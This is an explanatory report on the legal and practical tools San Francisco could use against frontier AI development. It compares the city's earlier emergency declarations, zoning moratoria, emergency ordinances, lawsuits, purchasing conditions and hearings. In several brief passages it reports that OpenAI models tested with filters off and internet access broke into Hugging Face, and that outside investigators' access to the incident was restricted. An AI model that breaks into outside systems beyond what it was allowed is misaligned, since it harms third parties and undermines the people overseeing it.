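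The move would still disrupt the companies' work. Researchers who sit together would have to split up or commute, and a lawyer would have to check which meetings they could hold on Howard Street. This might delay a project by days or weeks. A supporter could count that as a success, particularly if the publicity pushed Congress to act, but it wouldn't be the pause that Trazzi asked for.

Inspection would be even harder. To check a limit of 10^26 operations, the city would need to know how many chips a company was using, how fast they ran and for how long, and those records are on the company's own systems. At the speed assumed above, 50,000 chips would reach 10^26 operations in about 58 days and 10^25 in under six. An inspector visiting the office would have trouble telling an employee monitoring a forbidden run in Texas from one fixing a bug in ChatGPT.

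The company could also refuse to let the inspector in. In *Camara v. Municipal Court*, a 1967 case about a San Francisco apartment, the Supreme Court held that city housing inspectors generally need a warrant if the occupant objects, and it extended the rule to businesses the same day. A judge could issue a warrant, but the city would then need experts who knew which files to ask for.

San Francisco couldn't count on getting information from the state either. Companies send their summaries of internal risks to Cal OES in confidence, and SB 53 exempts these and the incident reports from public records requests. The attorney general and Cal OES may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but the law does not list cities among the recipients.

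A city inspector facing a hostile company would probably learn less than invited experts do, and even their access can be limited. OpenAI let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, examine the Hugging Face attack. Mission Local reported that the company restricted them to events between June 26 and July 13, although it had detected irregular activity in May, and that they agreed not to investigate how well its safeguards had worked.

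A lab can stop work quickly when its managers want to. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some internal work on its Astra model until it had stronger security controls. City Hall would have had to find out which projects were dangerous and who was working on them, which OpenAI's managers already knew.

The city's best source of information about violations would probably be the companies' employees. SB 53's whistleblower protections cover reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but an older California law protects workers who tell any government agency about a violation of a local rule. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for a slowdown, so someone might well have reported a secret training run to the city. By then, a judge would probably have blocked the order, and the run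 might have been legal if the company conducted it from Oakland.

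## What have San Francisco's earlier emergency declarations achieved?

San Francisco has already used an emergency order against technology companies. In April 2020, Mayor London Breed capped the fees that delivery apps such as DoorDash could charge restaurants, and the city later made the cap permanent. Mayors' emergency declarations over drugs and storms had more modest effects, helping city departments hire, buy and build faster. Officials have also used the word "emergency" for measures that were not legally local emergencies.

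| Measure | Legal form | Who had to act or obey | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate, 2019 | Board resolution | The city's environment department | A report due within 100 days |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Local emergency | City departments, landlords, delivery apps and other businesses | A permanent cap on delivery fees |
| Tenderloin overdoses, 2021 | Local emergency | City departments | A services center that stayed open for most of 2022 |
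| Fentanyl, 2025 | Ordinance | City departments | Faster hiring and contracting |
| Rent, September 2026 | A mayor's announcement, then ordinances | Landlords and city departments | Renter laws in October and November |
| El Niño, October 2026 | Local emergency | City departments | An extension to February 21, 2027 |

None of these closely matches what Stop the AI Race wanted, which was an order to private companies over a danger that had not yet arrived. The fee cap is the closest precedent for an order to private companies, and the El Niño declaration is the closest for acting before the danger arrives.

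### The cap on delivery fees

The fee cap was one of Breed's supplements to the COVID proclamation, issued while restaurants could not serve diners indoors and depended on takeout and delivery. *Mayor London Breed Announces Delivery Fee Cap to Support San Francisco Restaurants* (San Francisco Mayor's Office) reports that the city limited the apps' commission to 15 percent. If an app had been charging 30 percent, for example, its fee on a $40 order would have fallen from $12 to $6. The one-sentence rule, as reissued that June, made it "unlawful" for a delivery service to charge a restaurant more than 15 percent of an online order (San Francisco Mayor's Office, 2020).

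The cap was originally due to end when the emergency ended or when restaurants could reopen their dining rooms, whichever came first. In October, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors (2020) approved a version that kept the cap until restaurants could fill at least half of their indoor space. The next year the city made the cap permanent. If a mayor promised that an AI pause would be short, an AI company could cite this history to question that promise. A supporter of the pause could also cite it, because the emergency order let the supervisors see how the cap worked before they voted on a lasting one.

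The delivery apps DoorDash and Grubhub sued in July 2021, after the cap had become permanent. The coverage consulted mentions no lawsuit against the emergency order itself. Bloomberg Law's *Doordash Suit Against San Francisco Delivery-Fee Cap Scaled Back* (2022) reports that the companies argued the cap was unconstitutional and that the city was punishing them for supporting Proposition 22, a state measure that exempted them from California's rules on worker status.

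Law Street Media's *San Francisco, Calif. Judge Issues Mixed Ruling in Suit* reported that Judge Edward Chen dismissed much of the case in March 2022, including the retaliation claim. He let the companies continue to argue that the cap was confiscatory, meaning it kept them from earning a reasonable return. Courthouse News explained that he needed more evidence of how much the cap had hurt their profits. That July, according to Law Street Media, the two sides paused the case while the city considered an ordinance to exempt platforms that made certain concessions. The city was now negotiating over a cap it had imposed, though the coverage consulted doesn't show how the case ended.

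This is probably the best precedent the protesters have, since a San Francisco mayor ordered technology companies to change how they did business and more than a year passed before they sued. But the cap was a much smaller demand than a pause would be, because DoorDash could keep delivering food, while OpenAI and Anthropic would have to stop the work their investors are paying for. Restaurants could also check their own bills and complain about overcharges, but people outside a lab have no similar way to tell when it starts training a model. None of the reported claims against the cap relied on a state law like SB 53.

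### Overdoses in the Tenderloin

The Tenderloin emergency is a better guide to how supervisors might treat a long-standing danger. Breed proclaimed it on December 17, 2021, over a "sudden increase" in drug overdoses in the Tenderloin, a poor neighborhood near City Hall. Drugs had long been killing people there, so the city had to explain what had changed.

The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Concurring in Proclamation of Local Emergency* (2021) supported the declaration with figures that a judge could check. More than 700 people had died of overdoses in the city in 2020, far more than had died of COVID. Between June and November 2021, emergency calls about a "sick person" in the Tenderloin were more than 150 percent higher than in the same months of 2020. One nonprofit had increased its distribution of Narcan, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, by over 35 percent in one month.

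The motion contains no finding that San Francisco needed help from neighboring counties, although the state definition of a local emergency requires such a need. Breed's proclamation may have included one. Supporters of an AI declaration could cite this omission, but it would not help them much in court. The coverage consulted mentions no lawsuit over the Tenderloin emergency, and a judge doesn't have to accept a reading of the law just because it went unchallenged.

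The Board ratified the emergency on December 23 by eight votes to two, with Dean Preston and Shamann Walton against and Aaron Peskin absent. Connie Chan and Rafael Mandelman, who were still supervisors when the AI protesters arrived in 2026, voted in favor. By doing so, they accepted that a long-running problem can become a local emergency when it gets worse.

KQED reported that some supervisors had followed an informal custom of voting with the colleague whose district a measure affects. Matt Haney, who represented the Tenderloin, supported the emergency. One supervisor who voted yes promised to "watch this thing like a hawk", and others feared that Breed would use the emergency to criminalize drug use. If the Board applied its custom to AI, Matt Dorsey might have the key vote, because his district includes the headquarters of both OpenAI and Anthropic. His colleagues could reasonably decline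 to defer to him, since human extinction would affect their districts too.

All four of Breed's actions concerned the city's own work, and none included an order to a private business. City employees had to follow instructions from the head of the emergency department and help the city qualify for state and federal money. Departments could buy goods and services under emergency rules. The city could put up temporary facilities, even on sidewalks and in parks, without the usual permits or public notice.

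The city used these powers to open the Tenderloin Linkage Center, where people could meet basic needs and get help finding treatment or housing. The San Francisco Mayor's Office reported in *Tenderloin Emergency Operations Continue Following First 90 Days of Emergency Action* that the center had 15,600 visits in its first two months, made more than 3,200 connections to care and reversed 35 overdoses. The emergency also sped up hiring for 200 positions. Police made 162 arrests of drug dealers, up from 79 in an earlier period of the same length. The housing figures were much smaller. By March 4, 154 people had started the housing process through the center, and 56 of them had moved in.

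The emergency was due to expire on March 17, 2022, after 90 days. The San Francisco Standard (2022) reported that a further declaration would continue the state of emergency until June 30, but the mayor's office described it more narrowly, as a supplement that let the city keep its employees deployed in the neighborhood until then.

Residents told the Standard that they had seen little change. At a Board meeting that week, Supervisor Ahsha Safai said he was "absolutely appalled" by conditions on Mission Street and suggested that the focus on the Tenderloin was taking resources from other neighborhoods (SFist, 2022).

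The center closed on December 5, 2022, almost a month early. It had cost $22 million and its staff had reversed about 300 overdoses, or about $73,000 per reversal. That would be a very good price for saving a life, but bystanders or paramedics might have revived some of those people anyway. Among other useful things, the center also enrolled about 600 people for government benefits. SFist (2022) summarised the first rigorous study of the center as finding that it did some good, "but maybe not $22 million worth of good". Breed later described the results as mixed in KTVU's *San Francisco city leaders continue to grapple with the Tenderloin's long-standing issues*.

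Breed could open a building within weeks because the delays came mostly from the city's own rules, which an emergency let her waive. Waiving rules could not end the drug trade. In March she said that the neighborhood's problems were "decades in the making", which was true but hard to reconcile with a proclamation about a sudden increase. An AI emergency would have the same limit, because the dangers of frontier models don't come from the city's rules.

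### Preparing for El Niño

Mayor Lurie declared the El Niño emergency on October 23, 2026, five weeks after the march. "We are acting now," he said, to make sure departments had the resources they needed for the winter, as Maxwell reported. He was relying on a National Weather Service forecast that put the chance of a record-breaking El Niño at 83 percent, according to KQED. Governor Gavin Newsom had already declared a statewide emergency over the same weather, as CBS News reported on September 21, four days after the march, in *California declares state of emergency ahead of potentially historic El Niño*.

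Officials acted on a forecast about rain but not on one about AI, and a protester could fairly complain about that. They also chose to act early, which mayors don't always do for storms. In January 2023, Breed issued a proclamation only after a series of storms had begun, partly so that the city could recover its costs, according to the San Francisco Mayor's Office. But the rain forecast came from a government agency whose past predictions anyone can check, and the city could work out from it what to buy. With an equally confident forecast of losing control of AI, it would be less clear what to buy.

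The first big test came on November 18, when 2.64 inches of rain fell on downtown San Francisco, breaking the record for that date set in 1918. The water filled the city's 22 miles of underground storage, and residents made nearly 1,000 reports of flooding and sewer problems, according to Focal News' *Mayor Lurie Extends El Niño Emergency, Launches $500K Flood Relief Fund* (2026). The coverage consulted doesn't show how much damage the preparations prevented, and this would be hard to work out without seeing the same storm hit an unprepared city. An AI pause would be even harder to judge, because if no catastrophe came, supporters would credit the pause and the companies would say there had never been any danger.

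On December 8, Lurie extended the emergency by 60 days, to February 21, 2027. He brought in the health, homelessness and human services departments so that the city could open shelters quickly and keep hospitals running. Property owners who apply for the city's flood-protection grants of up to $100,000 now need only one contractor's bid instead of two. He also announced a $500,000 relief fund for small businesses, enough for 50 grants at the $10,000 maximum, but that money comes from existing funds. Officials urged residents to prepare for the storms but did not order them to.

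### Climate, fentanyl and rent

The other three measures used the word "emergency" without a proclaimed local emergency. The Board's 2019 climate resolution called for a report on cutting carbon emissions. The city has a Climate Action Plan, and the Office of the Mayor announced a five-year update to it in April 2026. But San Francisco might well have written such a plan anyway, so it is weak evidence that the word made a difference.

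Lurie's fentanyl measure was more substantial. He had promised to declare an emergency when he ran for mayor in 2024, but soon after taking office he introduced what he called "a package of Fentanyl State of Emergency Ordinances", ABC7 News reported. Despite its title, the measure did not declare a local emergency. The Board approved it in February 2025. It let the city bypass some procedures that had slowed the expansion of shelters and treatment, and gave officials more freedom to seek private money for them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Francisco gives new mayor expedited powers to tackle drug use, homelessness* (2025).

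The coverage consulted gives no reason for the change from a declaration to an ordinance, but the law suggests three possible reasons, all of which also apply to AI. By 2025 fentanyl was a well-known problem in San Francisco, and Breed had already declared an emergency over it, so Lurie would have struggled to call it unforeseen. Emergency powers also end when the emergency does, while an ordinance can stay in force for as long as the supervisors want. Finally, a mayor needs the Board's votes for a proclamation within seven days, so he might as well ask the Board for an ordinance instead.

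In January 2026, Lurie's office announced that overdose deaths in 2025 were the lowest since the fentanyl crisis began. The ordinance, changes in the drug supply, wider use of Narcan and the city's other programs may each have contributed, but the announcement's headline does not separate their effects.

The "rent emergency" of September 10, 2026, began as a speech in a park. *Mayor Lurie Unveils Sweeping Package With Immediate Actions*, from the San Francisco Mayor's Office, describes six proposed ordinances and more than $30 million in spending but does not mention an emergency proclamation. Most of the money, $27 million, was to keep about 650 very poor households in their homes after a federal program ran out, or about $41,500 per household.

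Gilman (2026), in *Lurie declares ‘rent emergency’ as S.F. rents spike due to AI boom*, attributed the rise in rents to AI, but the official announcement does not mention AI. Lurie came closest when he said in it, "We have lived through booms before". He declared an emergency, in the everyday sense, over a problem that the AI companies had probably helped to cause, but he did not blame them for it.

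Parts of the package became law within ten weeks. Lurie signed protections against evictions and hidden fees on October 29, and on November 19 he signed others that expanded legal help for tenants and dealt with sudden rent increases. Meg Heisler of the Anti-Displacement Coalition, a tenants' group, called the original package "incomplete", partly because landlords could still pressure tenants into accepting money to leave, Mission Local reported. Still, by Thanksgiving these ordinary ordinances had imposed more new legal duties on private landlords than either the Tenderloin or the El Niño emergency imposed on any private business.

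### Would a symbolic AI declaration be worth having?

If the supervisors had adopted a one-page resolution on September 22 declaring an AI emergency, OpenAI and Anthropic could still have continued training models, and the city would have gained no power to skip its contracting rules or fine anyone.

The resolution might still have been useful. All eleven supervisors would have had to vote, so the protesters would have learned where each one stood. The Board could have followed the climate resolution and given the emergency department 100 days, until December 31, to report on how the city's hospitals and dispatch center would cope with an attack by AI agents. Campaigners could also have told Congress that the home city of two leading labs considered their work an emergency, which would have been a stronger argument than a rally of two dozen people.

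The usual objection is that officials will overuse the word "emergency". San Franciscans heard it about rent in September and about storms in October. If they also hear it about AI, they may pay less attention when the city needs them to leave a flooded street. A related political worry is that supervisors can adopt a resolution with little effort and then tell the protesters that they have acted.

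People in a flood respond mainly to a message telling them which street to avoid, and few will check whether the mayor has issued a proclamation. Lurie still declared an emergency over El Niño six weeks after the rent announcement, and the coverage consulted gives no sign that anyone took it less seriously because of the earlier announcement. This evidence is thin, since nobody seems to have measured the effect, but the fear that repeated use will weaken the word "emergency" is also a guess.

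The objection is stronger against formal emergencies. When Breed proclaimed one over the Tenderloin, the city set aside permit rules, public notice and the Civil Service Commission's approval of contracts. A mayor who did that for every serious long-term problem would gradually remove City Hall's safeguards. A resolution about AI would not suspend any of them, so the supervisors could use the word "emergency" more freely in one.

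The political worry is harder to answer, because a resolution could become a substitute for action. Lurie avoided this by announcing the rent emergency together with ordinances and money, so people could judge him by whether the laws passed. Stop the AI Race had published no ordinance to attach to a declaration, so a supervisor would have had to write one.

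## What could the city do about AI without declaring an emergency?

San Francisco can restrict new buildings, pass laws, sue, set conditions on what it buys and lobby the state without proclaiming a local emergency. A lawsuit by the City Attorney comes closest to what the protesters wanted, because a judge can order a company to change what it does anywhere, including at a data center in Texas. But a judge would be very unlikely to order a general pause. The supervisors halted new data centers that autumn, but this did not stop OpenAI and Anthropic from developing models.

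| Tool | Who decides | How long it lasts | What it could reach at an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoning moratorium | Nine of the eleven supervisors | 45 days, extendable to two years | New or larger data centers |
| Interim zoning controls | Six supervisors | 18 months in the Mission labs case | New laboratory space |
| Emergency ordinance | Eight supervisors | 60 days, renewable | Training that people direct from the city |
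| Ballot measure | A majority of voters, for most ordinances | Usually until voters change it | The same, plus taxes |
| City Attorney's lawsuit | The City Attorney, then a judge | As long as the court orders | Conduct inside and outside the city |
| Purchasing conditions | Six supervisors | Until the Board repeals them | Products that the city buys |
| Disclosure of the city's AI use | Six supervisors | Until the Board repeals it | Information about those products |
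| Hearing | A committee or the Board | Usually one meeting | Testimony and records |
| Resolution or letter | Six supervisors, or the mayor alone | No set period | Nothing binding |

### The data center moratorium

Supervisor Shamann Walton proposed a 45-day moratorium on new data centers. *SF Supervisor Plans Moratorium on New Data Centers* (Maxwell, 2026) described it as a first step toward a permanent citywide ban. A week before the march, Walton said the city needed to know how data centers affected residents. "Until we know what that is, it needs to stop," he told Mission Local in *Amid rising fear over data centers* (2026). He represents District 10, the city's industrial southeast, where heavy truck traffic and a power plant that closed in 2006 have polluted the air for decades.

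On October 6, the Board of Supervisors unanimously approved a 45-day data center moratorium co-sponsored by Connie Chan, Jackie Fielder and Chyanne Chen. It stopped new data centers and the expansion of existing ones while planners studied their effects on water, electricity, air quality and land use, according to Maxwell's *San Francisco and Oakland Pass 45-Day Moratoriums on New Data Centers* (2026).

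The 45-day limit suggests that the Board relied on section 65858 of the California Government Code, which lets a city ban a land use temporarily while it works on permanent rules. *California Moratoria*, a catalogue of local measures, cites that section for a similar halt in El Monte. The city must find that approving more projects would pose a current and immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare, and four-fifths of its legislature must vote for the ban, which in San Francisco means nine supervisors. A proposed 45-day halt to luxury housing in the Mission failed in 2015 with seven votes, as Redmond (2015) reported in *The Mission moratorium goes down, narrowly*.

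San Francisco Planning's *Planning Code Changes and Interim Controls* gives November 30 as the moratorium's original end date. A 45-day moratorium ending then would have started on October 16, although Maxwell reported that it took effect immediately. The mayor's ten days to sign or veto legislation would explain the difference.

On November 17 the supervisors unanimously extended the moratorium by 10 months and 15 days, and Mayor Lurie signed the extension on November 23, according to The San Francisco Focal's *San Francisco Extends Data Center Moratorium to September 2027* (2026). Despite the September date in the title, an extension of that length counted from November 30 would run to mid-October 2027. Section 65858 allows one more extension, of up to a year.

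City planners had examined three standalone data centers but had no complete list of smaller ones inside other buildings, Maxwell (2026) reported in *SF Extends Data Center Moratorium, Citing Gaps in Environmental Impact Report*. They warned that the power grid was close to its transmission capacity and that a single 50-megawatt data center could use as much electricity as 25,000 new homes. No permit applications for new data centers were pending, but Walton argued that this was no reason to let the moratorium expire, according to The San Francisco Focal's *SF Supervisors Extend Data Center Moratorium to September 2027* (2026).

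Like the AI protesters, Walton wanted to stop an activity before anyone could show how much harm it would do, and all eleven supervisors voted with him twice. A protester could fairly ask why the supervisors would accept this argument about backup generators but not about human extinction. One reason is that the city can stop a data center by withholding a permit, but a researcher doesn't need a permit to train a model.

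The moratorium could affect model development only if a company wanted to train models in San Francisco. NOVVA, a data center in Bayview, had planned to grow from 9 to 36 megawatts by 2028, but those plans are on hold. If each AI chip and its cooling used 1.4 kilowatts, 36 megawatts could power about 25,000 chips. At the chip speed assumed earlier for the emergency order, they would need about 116 days to perform 10^26 operations, SB 53's threshold for a frontier model. A local data center of that size could in theory train a frontier model. But OpenAI and Anthropic already use much larger sites in other states, and the coverage consulted contains no mention of either planning to train models in San Francisco.

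Seattle has adopted a data center moratorium too. Seattle City Council's *City Council passes emergency data center moratorium and policy framework* says the measure "does not stop AI". San Francisco's permanent rules may also leave AI research unrestricted. The city's construction unions oppose a permanent ban and have asked officials to distinguish large commercial data centers from smaller research and development sites.

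### Research labs in the Mission

Supervisors can also impose interim zoning controls, temporary rules that apply while planners study permanent ones. These controls can restrict a land use without banning it. Fielder and Walton tried this in November 2025 in a light industrial zone mostly in the Mission. For 18 months, anyone opening a laboratory there would have needed case-by-case approval from the Planning Commission.

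The proposal originally covered every kind of laboratory. On December 15, an amendment by Supervisor Bilal Mahmood limited it to development and engineering labs operating outdoors, according to the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Land Use and Transportation Committee Meeting Minutes* (2025). The full Board adopted this version 11–0 the next day. AI researchers mostly work indoors, so the controls could hardly affect them.

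The final text of the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Interim Zoning Controls* (2025) still describes some research businesses as relying on AI innovations that "eliminate the jobs that PDR zoning seeks to maintain", where PDR means production, distribution and repair. Every supervisor voted for the resolution, which left nearly all of those businesses unaffected.

GrowSF, a political group that opposed the original proposal, celebrated the change in *Fielder tries, and fails, to ban research labs in the Mission* (2025). It credited Mahmood and the mayor's office with narrowing the proposal and wrote that nobody had recently proposed an outdoor lab in the Mission anyway. But the effort did not fail completely. The resolution also asked planners to study limits on the size and number of labs, and a year later the supervisors moved forward with Fielder's legislation on light industrial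 buildings.

A supervisor could try to go further by defining a "frontier AI laboratory" as a land use and banning new ones. This might stop Anthropic from moving into another building, but its present headquarters would stay open because zoning law normally protects existing businesses. The ban would need a land-use reason, such as noise, electricity use or the loss of industrial jobs. If supervisors said they were trying to prevent a catastrophe, the company could invoke SB 53's limit on local rules.

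### Emergency ordinances and ballot measures

The Board of Supervisors could impose the pause directly by passing an emergency ordinance. San Francisco's Charter allows one in a public emergency affecting life, health or property, and requires eight votes instead of the usual six. The ordinance takes effect when the mayor signs it or lets ten days pass without a veto, and it lasts 60 days unless the Board renews it. If supervisors had passed one on September 22 and Mayor Lurie had neither signed nor vetoed it, it would have been in force from October 2 to December 1.

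The supervisors would have to describe the emergency in terms a judge could check, but they wouldn't have to show that the city would likely need help from neighboring governments, the part of the state definition where the protesters' case is weakest. The Board could also write the details itself, including what counts as a frontier model and how a company could get a hearing.

The mayor would also have less control, because the eight supervisors needed to pass the ordinance could override his veto. The Board has bound private companies this way before. In April 2020, it used an emergency ordinance to require employers with 500 or more workers to provide up to two weeks of extra paid leave during the pandemic.

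SB 53 would make a city ordinance on AI very vulnerable to a legal challenge. Its clause on local rules explicitly lists ordinances, so the city could not argue that lawmakers had left them out, as it could with a mayor's order. The companies could also avoid the ordinance by directing training from Oakland.

Campaigners who couldn't find eight supervisors could collect signatures to put an ordinance on the ballot. Neither the mayor nor the Board can normally undo a law that voters adopt this way, so it would last much longer than 60 days. But SB 53 would limit it in the same way, because it would still be a local law. It would also be slow, because San Francisco now holds its regular elections in even-numbered years. A measure written after the march would ordinarily have had to wait until 2028.

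Voters could also tax AI companies. California's Constitution requires voter approval for a new city tax, and in late 2025 labor unions were working with Chan on a measure to raise the city's tax on companies with highly paid chief executives. A tax on AI companies would be easier to defend than a pause if its purpose were to raise money. It would make developing models in San Francisco more expensive, but companies could continue by paying it or avoid it by moving.

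### A lawsuit by the City Attorney

City Attorney David Chiu can sue a company without asking the mayor or the supervisors. California's Unfair Competition Law lets him sue on the public's behalf over unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices. He can ask a judge for an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it, and for penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a company deceived a million customers and the judge counted each one as a violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. Judges can set the amount much lower, but the possible penalty would still be a more serious threat than a $1,000 fine for disobeying an emergency order.

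Chiu has already used this law against AI businesses. In August 2024 he sued the operators of 16 websites that used AI to turn ordinary photographs into fake nude images. Those sites had harmed real people, and making such images without consent was already illegal, so the case was much simpler than a case over a model that might escape human control.

The easiest claim to prove against OpenAI or Anthropic would be deception. Suppose a company told customers that it tested every model in a sealed environment, and its own records showed that it didn't. The City Attorney could ask a judge to make the company correct the claim or carry out the promised tests. A lawsuit would also give the city access to internal documents that it can't easily get otherwise. But a deception claim wouldn't stop an honest company from developing dangerous models.

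A public nuisance claim would address the danger more directly. A public nuisance is an activity that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people, such as a factory polluting a neighborhood's air. San Francisco and nine other cities and counties used this theory to sue former makers of lead paint, which agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million after 19 years of litigation. A judge can issue a preliminary injunction much sooner, but only if the city shows early on that it has a good case.

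A judge can also stop a nuisance before it causes harm, though the city would need strong evidence that the harm was coming. Experts would disagree, as they would in a trial over an emergency declaration, but here the city would have the burden of proof.

The great advantage of a lawsuit is that SB 53's clause probably doesn't cover it. The clause displaces laws that a city adopts, and the City Attorney would be enforcing state laws much older than SB 53. The companies would answer that lawmakers chose transparency and gave only the attorney general the power to enforce SB 53. They could also ask the judge to stay out of a complex policy question, as California judges sometimes do in unfair competition cases. These arguments are good ones against a pause, but they are weaker against a claim that a company deceived its customers.

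A lawsuit could also reach conduct outside the city. In *Abbott Laboratories v. Superior Court* (2020), the California Supreme Court let a county prosecutor seek penalties for violations throughout the state. An injunction binds the company itself, so the company could not avoid it by moving its engineers to Oakland. An order covering training in Texas would raise harder constitutional questions, but a company that ignored it could still be in contempt of a California court.

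### The city as a customer

San Francisco has more freedom when it buys software than when it regulates a company. Six supervisors can pass an ordinance setting conditions for city contracts, subject to the mayor's veto. They could, for example, require an AI supplier to tell the city within 24 hours if a model the city uses has broken into another computer system. They could also bar the city from buying from any company training a more powerful model, but a judge might see this as an attempt to regulate the company's other work.

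A city boycott would cost a large AI company very little. In 2025 Lurie gave about 30,000 city employees access to Microsoft's Copilot assistant, which used an OpenAI model. If the city paid $30 a month per employee, the contract would be worth about $11 million a year. Anthropic raised more than 7,000 times that much in its share offering.

From 2017 to 2023, San Francisco boycotted companies based in states whose laws it opposed, first on LGBT rights and later also on abortion and voting. It ended the policy after officials found that it raised the city's costs and had little evident effect on those states. Rafael Mandelman, whom Stop AI later hoped to win over, sponsored the repeal.

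The city can at least find out what AI it uses. In December 2024 the Board approved an ordinance by Supervisor Hillary Ronen that requires a public inventory of every department's AI tools, listing each tool's purpose, accuracy, biases and limits. Ronen had discovered that the city's technology department "had no idea what AI the city was using", according to Gazetteer SF's *No one really knows how San Francisco’s government is using AI*. Known uses included detecting cyberattacks and confirming stroke diagnoses. The ordinance places no duty on OpenAI or Anthropic, but a good inventory would help officials work out which services would fail if the city had to switch off a dangerous model quickly.

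### Hearings, resolutions and letters

A supervisor can call for a hearing without writing a law. The Board could invite OpenAI to explain how its models broke into Hugging Face, and if the company refused, the Charter would let the Board subpoena witnesses and records. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, appeared before the supervisors in March 2026. First responders told the supervisors that Waymo's cars could block streets and delay emergency services.

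Four months later, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for the city's Fourth of July fireworks. The hearing gave supervisors no power over the cars, because two state agencies regulate them. But it did put the firefighters' complaints on the public record before the next failure, and an AI hearing could do the same for the security incidents.

Mayor Lurie responded to the July 4 failure by writing to the state's transportation secretary, Toks Omishakin. Lurie wanted driverless car companies to prove that they could cope with big crowds and changing traffic before deploying their cars at major events. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) noted that he had little authority to set such standards in San Francisco.

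Lurie wrote the Waymo letter even though he had championed driverless cars, and the tech industry generally, as good for the local economy. He could write a similar letter about AI and still support the industry. It could ask Governor Newsom to lower SB 53's reporting thresholds, so that companies would have to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face even if nobody was hurt. Such a letter would be legal and would take an afternoon to write. But Lurie wrote about Waymo after its cars had blocked streets in San Francisco, and the AI break-ins had caused no such disruption there.

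With six votes, the supervisors can pass a resolution urging others to act. On September 1, the day Stop AI began speaking at the Board's meetings, they adopted the resolution on Kaiser's use of AI, which called on Kaiser to revise its proposed contracts with mental health workers. Local News Matters reported that the contracts would have let Kaiser replace therapists with AI, lay off clinicians and exclude them from decisions about how to provide care.

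That request had several advantages over the protesters' demand. It concerned particular contracts that Kaiser could change, and a union had already raised the issue in its negotiations. The city also buys Kaiser health coverage for many of its employees, so the company had some reason to listen. A resolution asking OpenAI to pause would put less pressure on the company. A narrower request would be more useful, such as one for an independent investigation of how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked before the Hugging Face attack.

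### Which tool comes closest to a pause?

An emergency ordinance is closest to the protesters' wording, since it could order a pause and take effect within days, but a judge would probably block it almost immediately. A lawsuit is less like what they asked for but has a better chance of changing what a lab does.

Trazzi addressed the mayor and the Board, but City Attorney Chiu, who is elected separately, decides whether to sue. For a lawsuit, campaigners would have had to persuade one official instead of eight supervisors. They would also have needed to bring him a case he could prove, and a forecast of human extinction would not be enough.

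The Hugging Face attack would be a more promising basis for a lawsuit. The City Attorney could argue that testing models' hacking ability with their filters off and a route to the internet open was an unfair business practice, and ask a judge to require OpenAI to run such tests only on computers with no internet connection. OpenAI could still win, especially if it had already fixed the problem. But such an order would probably have prevented the attack, and it would also cover tests the company ran outside San Francisco, such as in Oakland.
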